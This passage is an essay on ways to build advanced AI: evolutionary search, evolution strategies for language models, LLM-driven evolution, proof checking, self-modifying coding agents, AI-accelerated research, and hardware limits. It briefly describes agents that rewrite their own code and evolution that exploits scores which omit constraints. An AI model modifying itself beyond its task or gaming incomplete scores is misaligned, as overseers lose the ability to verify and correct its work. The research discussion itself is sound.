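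Newer measures try to compare what the evolved things do or look like. ASAL, a method that Akarsh Kumar and colleagues introduced at the end of 2024, uses a neural network trained on images and text to measure how much each picture of a simulation differs from the earlier ones. It searches for simulations that keep changing by this measure. This avoids counting trivial changes in code, but the results depend on which differences the network detects.

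### Novelty search, POET and Core War

If fitness scores mislead, one remedy is to do without them. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search selects whatever behaves most differently from what came before. A candidate's novelty is

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

the average distance between its behaviour and the k most similar behaviours so far. In their maze experiments, a robot's behaviour was the place where it ended up. On the harder maze, selection for closeness to the exit solved the problem in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39 of 40. A robot that reached the dead end gained nothing once others had been there, so selection favoured robots that went elsewhere.

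Novelty search works well in a closed maze because there are a limited number of places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering off in any direction, and the method lost most of its advantage. The space of possible minds is much larger than a maze, so a search for intelligence would need some way to tell interesting novelty from uninteresting novelty.

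POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues presented in 2019, changes the environment along with the population. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, makes altered copies of the courses, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers from one course on the others. Some walkers learned to cross courses that the same training method could not master from scratch. The limit on progress then became the hand-designed course generator rather than the walkers. The original generator could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, so POET eventually ran short of new courses. A 2020 version with a richer generator kept producing new courses, and walkers that solved them, for much longer.

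Competitors can supply a changing environment without any such generator. In Core War, programs called warriors share one memory and try to make each other crash. Ray thought in 1991 that such programs were unlikely to evolve, because Redcode, the language they are written in, is so brittle. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Digital Red Queen* by having an LLM write the changes, and they evolved each new warrior against all the earlier ones. The warriors became more robust against opponents in general, but separate runs converged on similar behaviour, which suggests that the competition was pushing them towards one good strategy rather than an endless variety.

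### Evolution strategies

People who use evolution to train neural networks usually have a more modest aim than open-ended novelty. They want better parameters for a network whose design they have already chosen, and the usual method is an evolution strategy. Let θ be the list of the network's parameters. The program makes N variants by adding random noise to every parameter, so that variant i has the parameters θ + σεᵢ. Here εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. The program tests each variant, obtains its reward Rᵢ, and updates the network by

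θ_new = θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N), where Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

The step size α determines how much the network's parameters change. Suppose three variants add noise of +1, 0 and −1 to one parameter and earn rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their Z values are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the parameter goes up by 0.82α. The bad variant contributes as much as the good one, because the update moves the parameter in the direction opposite to the bad variant's noise.

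Evolution strategies differ greatly from natural selection, because no variant survives intact. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that with small enough noise, the average update approaches the one that gradient descent would make. Gradient descent, the method used to train Stern's perceptron and most other neural networks, calculates this update directly. An evolution strategy has to estimate it from rewards, but also works when the update can't be calculated directly.

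The estimate gets noisier as parameters multiply. At any moment there is one direction in which the reward rises fastest, and a network with d parameters has d − 1 directions at right angles to it. Each variant moves at random in all of them. In the simplest case, according to Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, the average update moves a distance α in the useful direction and about

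α√((d − 1)/N)

sideways. For 7 billion parameters and 30 variants, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times the useful movement. To make them equal, one would need about 7 billion variants.

This made evolution strategies look hopeless for large networks. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI had used them to train fairly small networks from scratch to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. The networks performed about as well as those trained by reinforcement learning, but typically needed several times as much experience. The training was easy to split across many processors, and with 1,440 of them a simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes. For years afterwards, researchers applied the method to networks of at most a few million parameters.

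### Evolution strategies for language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the parameters of LLMs with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 variants. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared the results with two forms of RL, PPO and GRPO. The accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 31.2 per cent to 66.8 with the evolution strategy, to 55.1 with PPO and to 54.2 with the better GRPO setting. Across seven models, the average gain was 36.4 points with the evolution strategy, 17.9 with PPO and about 21 with GRPO.

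Developers had already trained all seven models by gradient descent, which may be why so few variants were enough. *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that such training leaves a network in a broad region where many random changes do little harm, and that only a few directions of change matter much for a new task. It cites a finding that a model could learn mathematical reasoning tasks by changing just 13 parameters.

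Dailey and colleagues found that for much of a training run, all 30 variants did worse than the network they came from, yet the network kept improving. The formula helps explain this. With the settings they used for the 7-billion-parameter model, the update, which averages the variants, moves half as far in the useful direction as a typical variant but only an eleventh as far sideways. If the harm grows with the square of the sideways distance, as their model assumes, the update does less than a hundredth of the damage. Ordinary selection does not benefit from this averaging. When they followed only the best of the 30 variants, scaled down to a small step, the network improved more slowly.

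The advantage over RL mostly disappeared when the comparison was repeated. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested two small models on four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases. They describe the evolution strategy as within 3 or 4 points of GRPO, but their table shows a gap of 22 points in one case. For the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues had reported at most 14.8 per cent for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues got 56.4 per cent. Different implementations and test conditions may explain the difference, but the first comparison probably made GRPO look much weaker than it is.

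Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged what the model already knew. The model's score on an older test of common sense fell by about 10 per cent, and kept falling after its Countdown score had stopped improving. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, as expected from so much sideways movement. *Hyper-ES* (2026) tries to prevent this drift by searching only a small set of directions known to reduce the loss.

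Sarkar and colleagues made very large populations practical. Noise for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs normally takes almost 17 million random numbers per variant. Their method, EGGROLL, needs only 8,192 because it generates the noise by multiplying two lists of 4,096 numbers. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35 per cent, against 23 with GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. A 14-billion-parameter model rose from 13 to 30 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but GRPO needed too much memory to be run for comparison. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, later tested a variant that needs less computation in fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. It beat EGGROLL in eleven and never did significantly worse, but both are evolution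 strategies, so this comparison doesn't show how evolution performs against other methods.

These models, too, had learned language by gradient descent before evolution began. In a separate experiment, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch by evolution, with populations of up to 1,048,576. At the largest population, the model predicted text somewhat better than a network of similar size trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, with a loss of 3.40 bits per character-sized unit against 3.58. Both losses are poor by the standards of current language models, and the evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Evolving a model from scratch could make sense if text became scarce and computation very cheap, but at present gradient descent gives a network its initial ability with far less computation.

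## What happens when the methods are combined?

Researchers now apply evolution strategies to language models that gradient descent has already trained, which combines two of Chalmers's methods. Other systems combine the methods more closely. An LLM can supply the variation in artificial evolution, a hand-written logic program can check an LLM's proofs, and AI systems now write much of the code that trains their successors. Combining two methods helps most when one is strong where the other is weak.

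### An LLM as the source of mutations

Artificial evolution stalls partly because random changes usually break a program, and several useful ones hardly ever occur together. An LLM trained on a lot of code can rewrite many lines at once and still produce a program that runs. It is much less reliable at judging whether the new program is better, but evolution uses a test to select programs instead.

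*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system of this kind developed at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a program that scores candidates, and a skeleton in which one function can change. In each round, FunSearch picks two of the better versions of this function and shows them to the LLM in order of score, followed by the heading of a third version for the LLM to complete. It then runs the new version and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise, it stores the program with its score, and later rounds can build on it. FunSearch keeps the programs in separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island, so that a population stuck at a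 local maximum doesn't keep using computing time.

One problem they tried, the cap set problem, is to choose as many points as possible from an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, without any three lying on a line. A line that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. In two dimensions, the largest such set has 4 of the 9 points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest set previously found had 496. FunSearch's skeleton started with an empty set and repeatedly added the highest-priority point that did not complete a line. Only the function that assigned the priorities evolved, and at first it gave every point the same priority. The best version produced a set of 512 points, though only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large.

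FunSearch needed both the LLM and evolution. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests on a related problem, whose perfect solution has 3,003 vectors. FunSearch found a perfect solution in two of five runs, after writing about two million programs. When the LLM saw only the initial program every time, so that nothing evolved, no run succeeded. The researchers also replaced the LLM with random mutations from a hand-made list. Every run remained at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had tuned the mutations to be able to reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had to add by hand. Even so, the random mutations did better than the researchers had expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the selection process contributed much of FunSearch's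 performance.

People contributed too. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one of the evolved programs and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically in groups of three. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which made much larger problems manageable. This raised the lower bound on the long-run growth of cap sets from a factor of 2.2180 per dimension to 2.2202. It was the largest improvement in 20 years, but the proven upper limit is still much higher, at 2.756.

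### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch could evolve one function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a small LLM, and larger LLMs did not help. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), works on whole files with hundreds of lines and can spend hours testing a single candidate. Its LLM receives several earlier programs with their scores and returns a list of passages to replace. Thousands of samples are enough, and better LLMs give better results. Improving LLMs by machine learning therefore also improves this form of evolution, without any change to the evolutionary algorithm.

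AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that, applied at two levels, takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method with 48 for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The saving compounds, because one can apply the method to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows there are six levels, and the number of multiplications changes by a factor of

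(48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88,

a reduction of about 12 per cent. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known methods for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

The search program evolved from a standard one in 15 mutations, which changed its starting values, its loss function and how it adjusted its numbers. Some added dozens of lines. In Avida, by comparison, even two particular one-instruction mutations rarely occurred in the same birth.

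Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Some of the improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. On a problem posed by Erdős, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The computer scientist Ernest Davis counted thirteen mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded and four on which FunSearch did. He pointed out that nobody outside Google could use or study AlphaEvolve at the time.

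Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues, one of them a developer of AlphaEvolve, later tried the system on a larger collection of problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), there were 67 problems, and AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach doesn't seem to depend on anything peculiar to Google.

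Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve made one important part of the training program 23 per cent faster on average, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Since Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's mutations, the system had improved the training of its own LLM. But by Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable loss, so 1 per cent more compute lowers it by only about 0.15 per cent. A self-improving loop needs much larger gains, or a great many of them, to make a noticeable difference to the model.

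More gains may have followed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers now regularly use the system in designing the company's next AI chips, and that in two days it found better rules for managing a memory cache, a job that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own claims, and the paper doesn't say how much the chips improved.

### The need for a good score

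AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score every candidate. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tasks that require manual experiments. The score is much more useful if it also shows which of two failures came closer to success. For example, a cap set of 500 points scores higher than one of 480 even if neither breaks the record, so selection can favor the larger one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no way to score failed proofs that finely. Avida's populations had the same problem when they were rewarded only for the hardest function. An LLM can make larger changes than random mutation, but it still needs intermediate steps that improve the score.

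People have to write the score, and this can take much longer than it seems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the team set up most of its mathematical experiments in a matter of hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using the system spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scores that led it to valid solutions. If a score leaves out a constraint, evolution will favour candidates that violate it. Novikov and colleagues guarded against one such error in the matrix problem by rounding every number in a candidate to the nearest whole or half number before scoring it. Without the rounding, a method that was only approximately correct might have passed.

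Using machine learning to propose mutations makes useful changes much less rare, which largely removes one weakness of artificial evolution. But evolution still depends on a score that people must design. Machine learning also depends on such a score when it uses reinforcement learning, so combining the two methods can't be expected to remove the need for one.

### Learned guesses and logical checks

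In mathematics, a hand-written program can check an LLM's work completely. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, combines a language model with the proof checker Lean. Suppose it has to prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The model might propose a proof by induction. Lean applies this step and returns two smaller goals: to show that 0 × 1 is even, and to show that if n(n + 1) is even, so is (n + 1)(n + 2). If the model proposes a logically invalid step, Lean returns an error. The search continues until no goals remain, and AlphaProof then trains the model on the successful proofs.

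Lean guarantees that every step is valid, but it doesn't determine which step to try. Cyc's builders handled the same problem by writing special inference programs by hand. AlphaProof's network learns from experience which steps are promising, so nobody has to write such programs for each kind of problem. Lean's checks also catch the typical fault of LLMs, which is to produce a convincing argument with a mistake in it.

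AlphaProof also gets round the problem that a proof is either right or wrong. DeepMind used an LLM to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, which gave the system plenty of easy problems to start with. Mistranslations did little harm, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still useful practice. When AlphaProof could not solve a competition problem, it used variations of the problem as stepping stones. It generated these itself, so nobody had to design them, and trained on the ones it could prove until it could prove the original.

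At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. People had first translated the problems into Lean. One solution took minutes and others up to three days, while the students had nine hours for all six problems. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra was using Lean to settle Erdős problems that had been open for decades.

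Researchers have also combined such systems with evolution. Georgiev, Tao and their colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system, to propose constructions for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, an LLM-based system, then derived a general formula and a proof, and AlphaProof helped to translate parts of the argument into Lean, a logic program that checks proofs.

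Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. In most other fields, nobody can write such a statement.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

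One system evolves coding agents. An agent consists of an LLM and a program that gives it tools and instructions, and only the program evolves. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

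On SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A human programmer might have made the same kinds of changes. For example, later agents could view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and could make several attempts at a problem and have an LLM choose the best.

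Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the modifications and improved agents made none. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, each new agent modified itself, with no archive, so a bad change made all later progress harder. With the archive, the system could return to older agents or keep developing a line of agents that had temporarily got worse. The score fell twice in the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, and the ancestry of a successful program in Avida also included harmful steps.

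The control without self-modification suggests that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving agents, which is roughly what Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires. But 80 rounds can't show whether such gains would continue, and the skill is narrow. Still, the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and tests replaced the daily help that Eurisko had needed from Lenat.

Part of the measured gain comes from choosing the agent with the highest score. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used for selection but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. The SWE-bench figure is also from tasks used for selection, so it is probably somewhat too high. The improvements are still real, because they carry over to other LLMs. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used during evolution, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks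 and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

Better tools can improve an LLM's performance, but presumably only up to a point. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the resulting agent was still worse than the best commercial ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench. That is a larger improvement than Zhang and colleagues achieved with an unchanged LLM. They suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training program and so improve the LLM itself, but they did not try this because of the computation it would take.

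Later work has removed other restrictions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, the agent and all its descendants. This makes sense if a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent alters its tools while working on a problem. In Hyperagents, a system from 2026, the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents with gains in more than one field and calls it fully open-ended, which is a strong claim given how many earlier systems stalled.

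### Does AI-written code revive direct programming?

If an AI system can do most of the work of writing and maintaining rules, direct programming may be worth another look. Google already uses one rule of this sort, which AlphaEvolve discovered, to help assign computing jobs to machines. Let c be the processor capacity that a job requires divided by the capacity free on a machine, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The machine's score is

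−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half the free processor capacity and half the free memory, the score is −3. If it would take half the processor capacity but only an eighth of the memory, the score is −4.875. The rule thus avoids filling up a machine's processors while most of its memory is still free, because no further job could then use that memory. On average, it recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

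Anyone can read this rule, as they could read XCON's. Google chose it over a system trained by deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can understand and correct it and partly because it worked better. Nobody had to interview experts to find it, because a simulator of Google's data centres showed which versions were good. There is no such simulator for common sense. An LLM could write millions of assertions for Cyc, but machine learning would have supplied the knowledge, since the LLM learned it from text. The rules would mainly make that knowledge easier to inspect.

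AI companies mostly use AI-written code in the programs that train their models. A training program loads data, divides calculations among chips and adjusts a network's parameters. It contains almost none of the knowledge that the finished model will have. So when Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrites part of the program that will train its successor, the developers are extending machine learning, as engineers did more slowly when they wrote such programs by hand. A machine that wrote an intelligent successor rule by rule would revive direct programming in Chalmers's sense, or something close to it, but companies do not build their models this way.

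The distinction affects his argument less than one might think. If machine learning reaches human level first, and AI systems can do much of the engineering needed to improve it, extending it will take less human labour than it does today.

### How much faster is AI research?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated their output with the latest model relative to what it would have been without AI. The median estimate was about four times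 as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and tells it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic's real training programs presumably have much less waste, so this result doesn't mean that real training has become 52 times faster. But the comparison between the two models is fair, since both had the same task. As with AlphaEvolve, the goal was clear and the results were easy to measure.

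Claude has also done research on an open problem, which is how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers worked on it for about a week and closed 23 per cent of the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

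A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked several models what they would have done instead. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. But in 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models may therefore be useful for catching mistakes without having better judgement than researchers overall.

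In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. These figures come from the company that sells Claude, and its own models did the rating.

Even so, Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. This is compatible with a large increase in the amount of code. Suppose writing code takes up half of a research project's time and becomes eight times as fast. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

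Outside researchers have also found that agents can do the work without getting a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome on one of the two questions. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they are a useful check on Anthropic's figures because the judges knew the questions well and had not built the agents.

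In software development more generally, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads, so much of the extra code had not yet led to anything people wanted to use. An AI company may do better, because it can quickly measure whether a change makes its training program faster. Finding out whether a line of research is worth pursuing takes longer, and Anthropic says that Claude is still well behind its researchers in choosing goals.

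## Is hardware or software the tighter limit?

AI systems that write code can speed up the search for better algorithms, but they can do much less to help build chip factories and power stations faster. How much they help therefore depends on whether software or hardware limits AI progress more. In 2010, Chalmers thought software was the tighter limit. He wrote that people still had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

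Others relied on those trends to argue that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. According to *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), they expected processing power greater than a human brain's to become cheap within several decades, and thought people would probably write the software within two decades after that.

Chalmers was right that an important algorithm was missing, since the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, wasn't introduced until 2017. But developers have made much of their progress since then by running similar algorithms on far more chips, so hardware is now a better guide to AI progress than it was in 2010.

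### The growth of training runs

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a likely range of four to six. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times as much, and at fivefold growth it takes

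log 400 / log 5 ≈ 3.7 years.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the trend would reach that point in the spring of 2029, or late that year at fourfold growth.

By September 2026 the trend implied a run of over 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Grok 4's was still the largest on record. Growth may have slowed, or companies may no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their runs. The hardware for larger runs seems to exist. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026.

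Spending has risen steeply too. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months. Performance was growing about 2.5-fold a year and cost 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rose by only about a third each year.

The world's supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing capacity of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. A 100-day run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145,000 H100s, if each performed as well as in the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world's total for January 2026 as 15 million H100-equivalents, so the run would use about 1 per cent of them. If runs grow fivefold a year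 and the supply 2.5-fold, this share doubles every year and passes 100 per cent in about seven years. Longer runs and less precise arithmetic could postpone that, but the two trends can't both continue far into the 2030s.

### Power, chips, data and latency

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
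|---|---|
| Power, for a network of US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency matters because training is a sequence of steps. In each step, data must pass through the network's layers in order, and the next step cannot start until this is done. Developers can process more tokens per step, but beyond a certain number the extra tokens contribute less and less. Latency therefore limits how much useful training developers can fit into a few months, however many chips they buy.

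Epoch expected power to run short first. Training Llama 3.1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama 3.1, or around 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together used about 20 gigawatts when Epoch made the estimate.

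So far, construction has kept up with this forecast. Epoch thought single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely to be possible by 2030, and by September 2026 a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic already had about 1.1 gigawatts, at a cost of $35 billion. The forecast for chips looks plausible too. Epoch assumed that a single training run might use the equivalent of 100 million H100s. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year from 15 million, it will reach almost 600 million by January 2030, and such a run would need about a sixth of it.

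Training also competes with other uses. Epoch AI estimated that AI's power demand was split about equally among training, experiments and answering users. In May 2026, demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the cloud companies that build most of the data centres were on course to spend more on equipment than they earned from their operations. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still found that the main trends could feasibly continue to the end of the decade, but listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.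 Local opposition is another obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to The Economist, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

An online essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. If human-level AI hasn't arrived before the slowdown, hardware limits would delay it considerably, and most further gains would have to come from better software.

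### How far away is the physical limit?

Physics sets a much more distant limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 uses 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Comparing this with the minimum requires an assumption about how many bits an operation erases. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers to get a 16-bit result erases at least 16 bits, because 32 go in and 16 come out. The minimum for erasing 16 bits is 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and the H100 uses about 15 million times as much. A real circuit also erases many intermediate results, but even if it erases 1,000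 bits per operation, the H100 uses about 240,000 times the minimum.

The efficiency of such chips improved by about 28 per cent a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate they would reach the limit in 50 to 67 years, depending on which assumption is right. Ordinary transistors will probably stop improving long before then. In principle, a computer that never erased anything could go below the limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

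### How much hardware the three methods need

Of the three methods, direct programming depends least on hardware. Faster hardware does help some programs, such as Deep Blue, which used special chips to look further ahead in chess. But it would not have added rules to XCON, because people wrote those by hand.

Machine learning depends much more on hardware. Hardware's capacity for long reasoning has recently grown faster than the raw number of operations it can perform. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

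Artificial evolution would need by far the most computation if it had to repeat natural selection. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is almost 12 powers of ten short of Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹. On H100s, 10⁴¹ operations would use as much energy as the world now uses in over 100 million years. Even at Landauer's limit, with only 16 bits erased per operation, they would use about eight years' worth. Only a far more efficient evolutionary algorithm could make this route practical, so artificial evolution also depends heavily on software.

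### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less compute. If one method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a newer one needs 10²⁴, efficiency has tripled. Researchers can measure this directly by training a model with each method. To measure progress over many years, they usually take the compute and performance of published models, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and credit the rest to better methods, so any error in the compute figures carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress.

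*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several estimates of how fast AI training is becoming more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that methods for training on text became about three times as efficient each year. By 2026, reaching the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less compute, or about 2.5 times less each year. For the whole process, including the training that follows the text stage, one estimate is 3.5 times a year and another, by Ho in 2026, is 10 times. Among estimates based on benchmark scores instead of loss, the lowest is about 6 times a year and the highest is between 16 and 60 times.

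Over three years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 27-fold and a sixtyfold one to 216,000-fold, so these estimates can't all be measuring the same thing. Those based on loss, for instance, miss much of what reinforcement learning adds. By one estimate, teaching models to reason at length improved them as much as a tenfold increase in compute for training on text would have, though the models then cost more to run. The highest figures also come from measuring how efficiently developers can match a score that somebody has already reached. That is easier than setting a new record, partly because they can train on the stronger model's output. Researchers also disagree about how much of the progress comes from better data, which some consider the main source.

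The important figure for extendibility is the improvement that better methods bring to the best systems. Methods that cut the cost of last year's model sixtyfold could improve the best systems by much less.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

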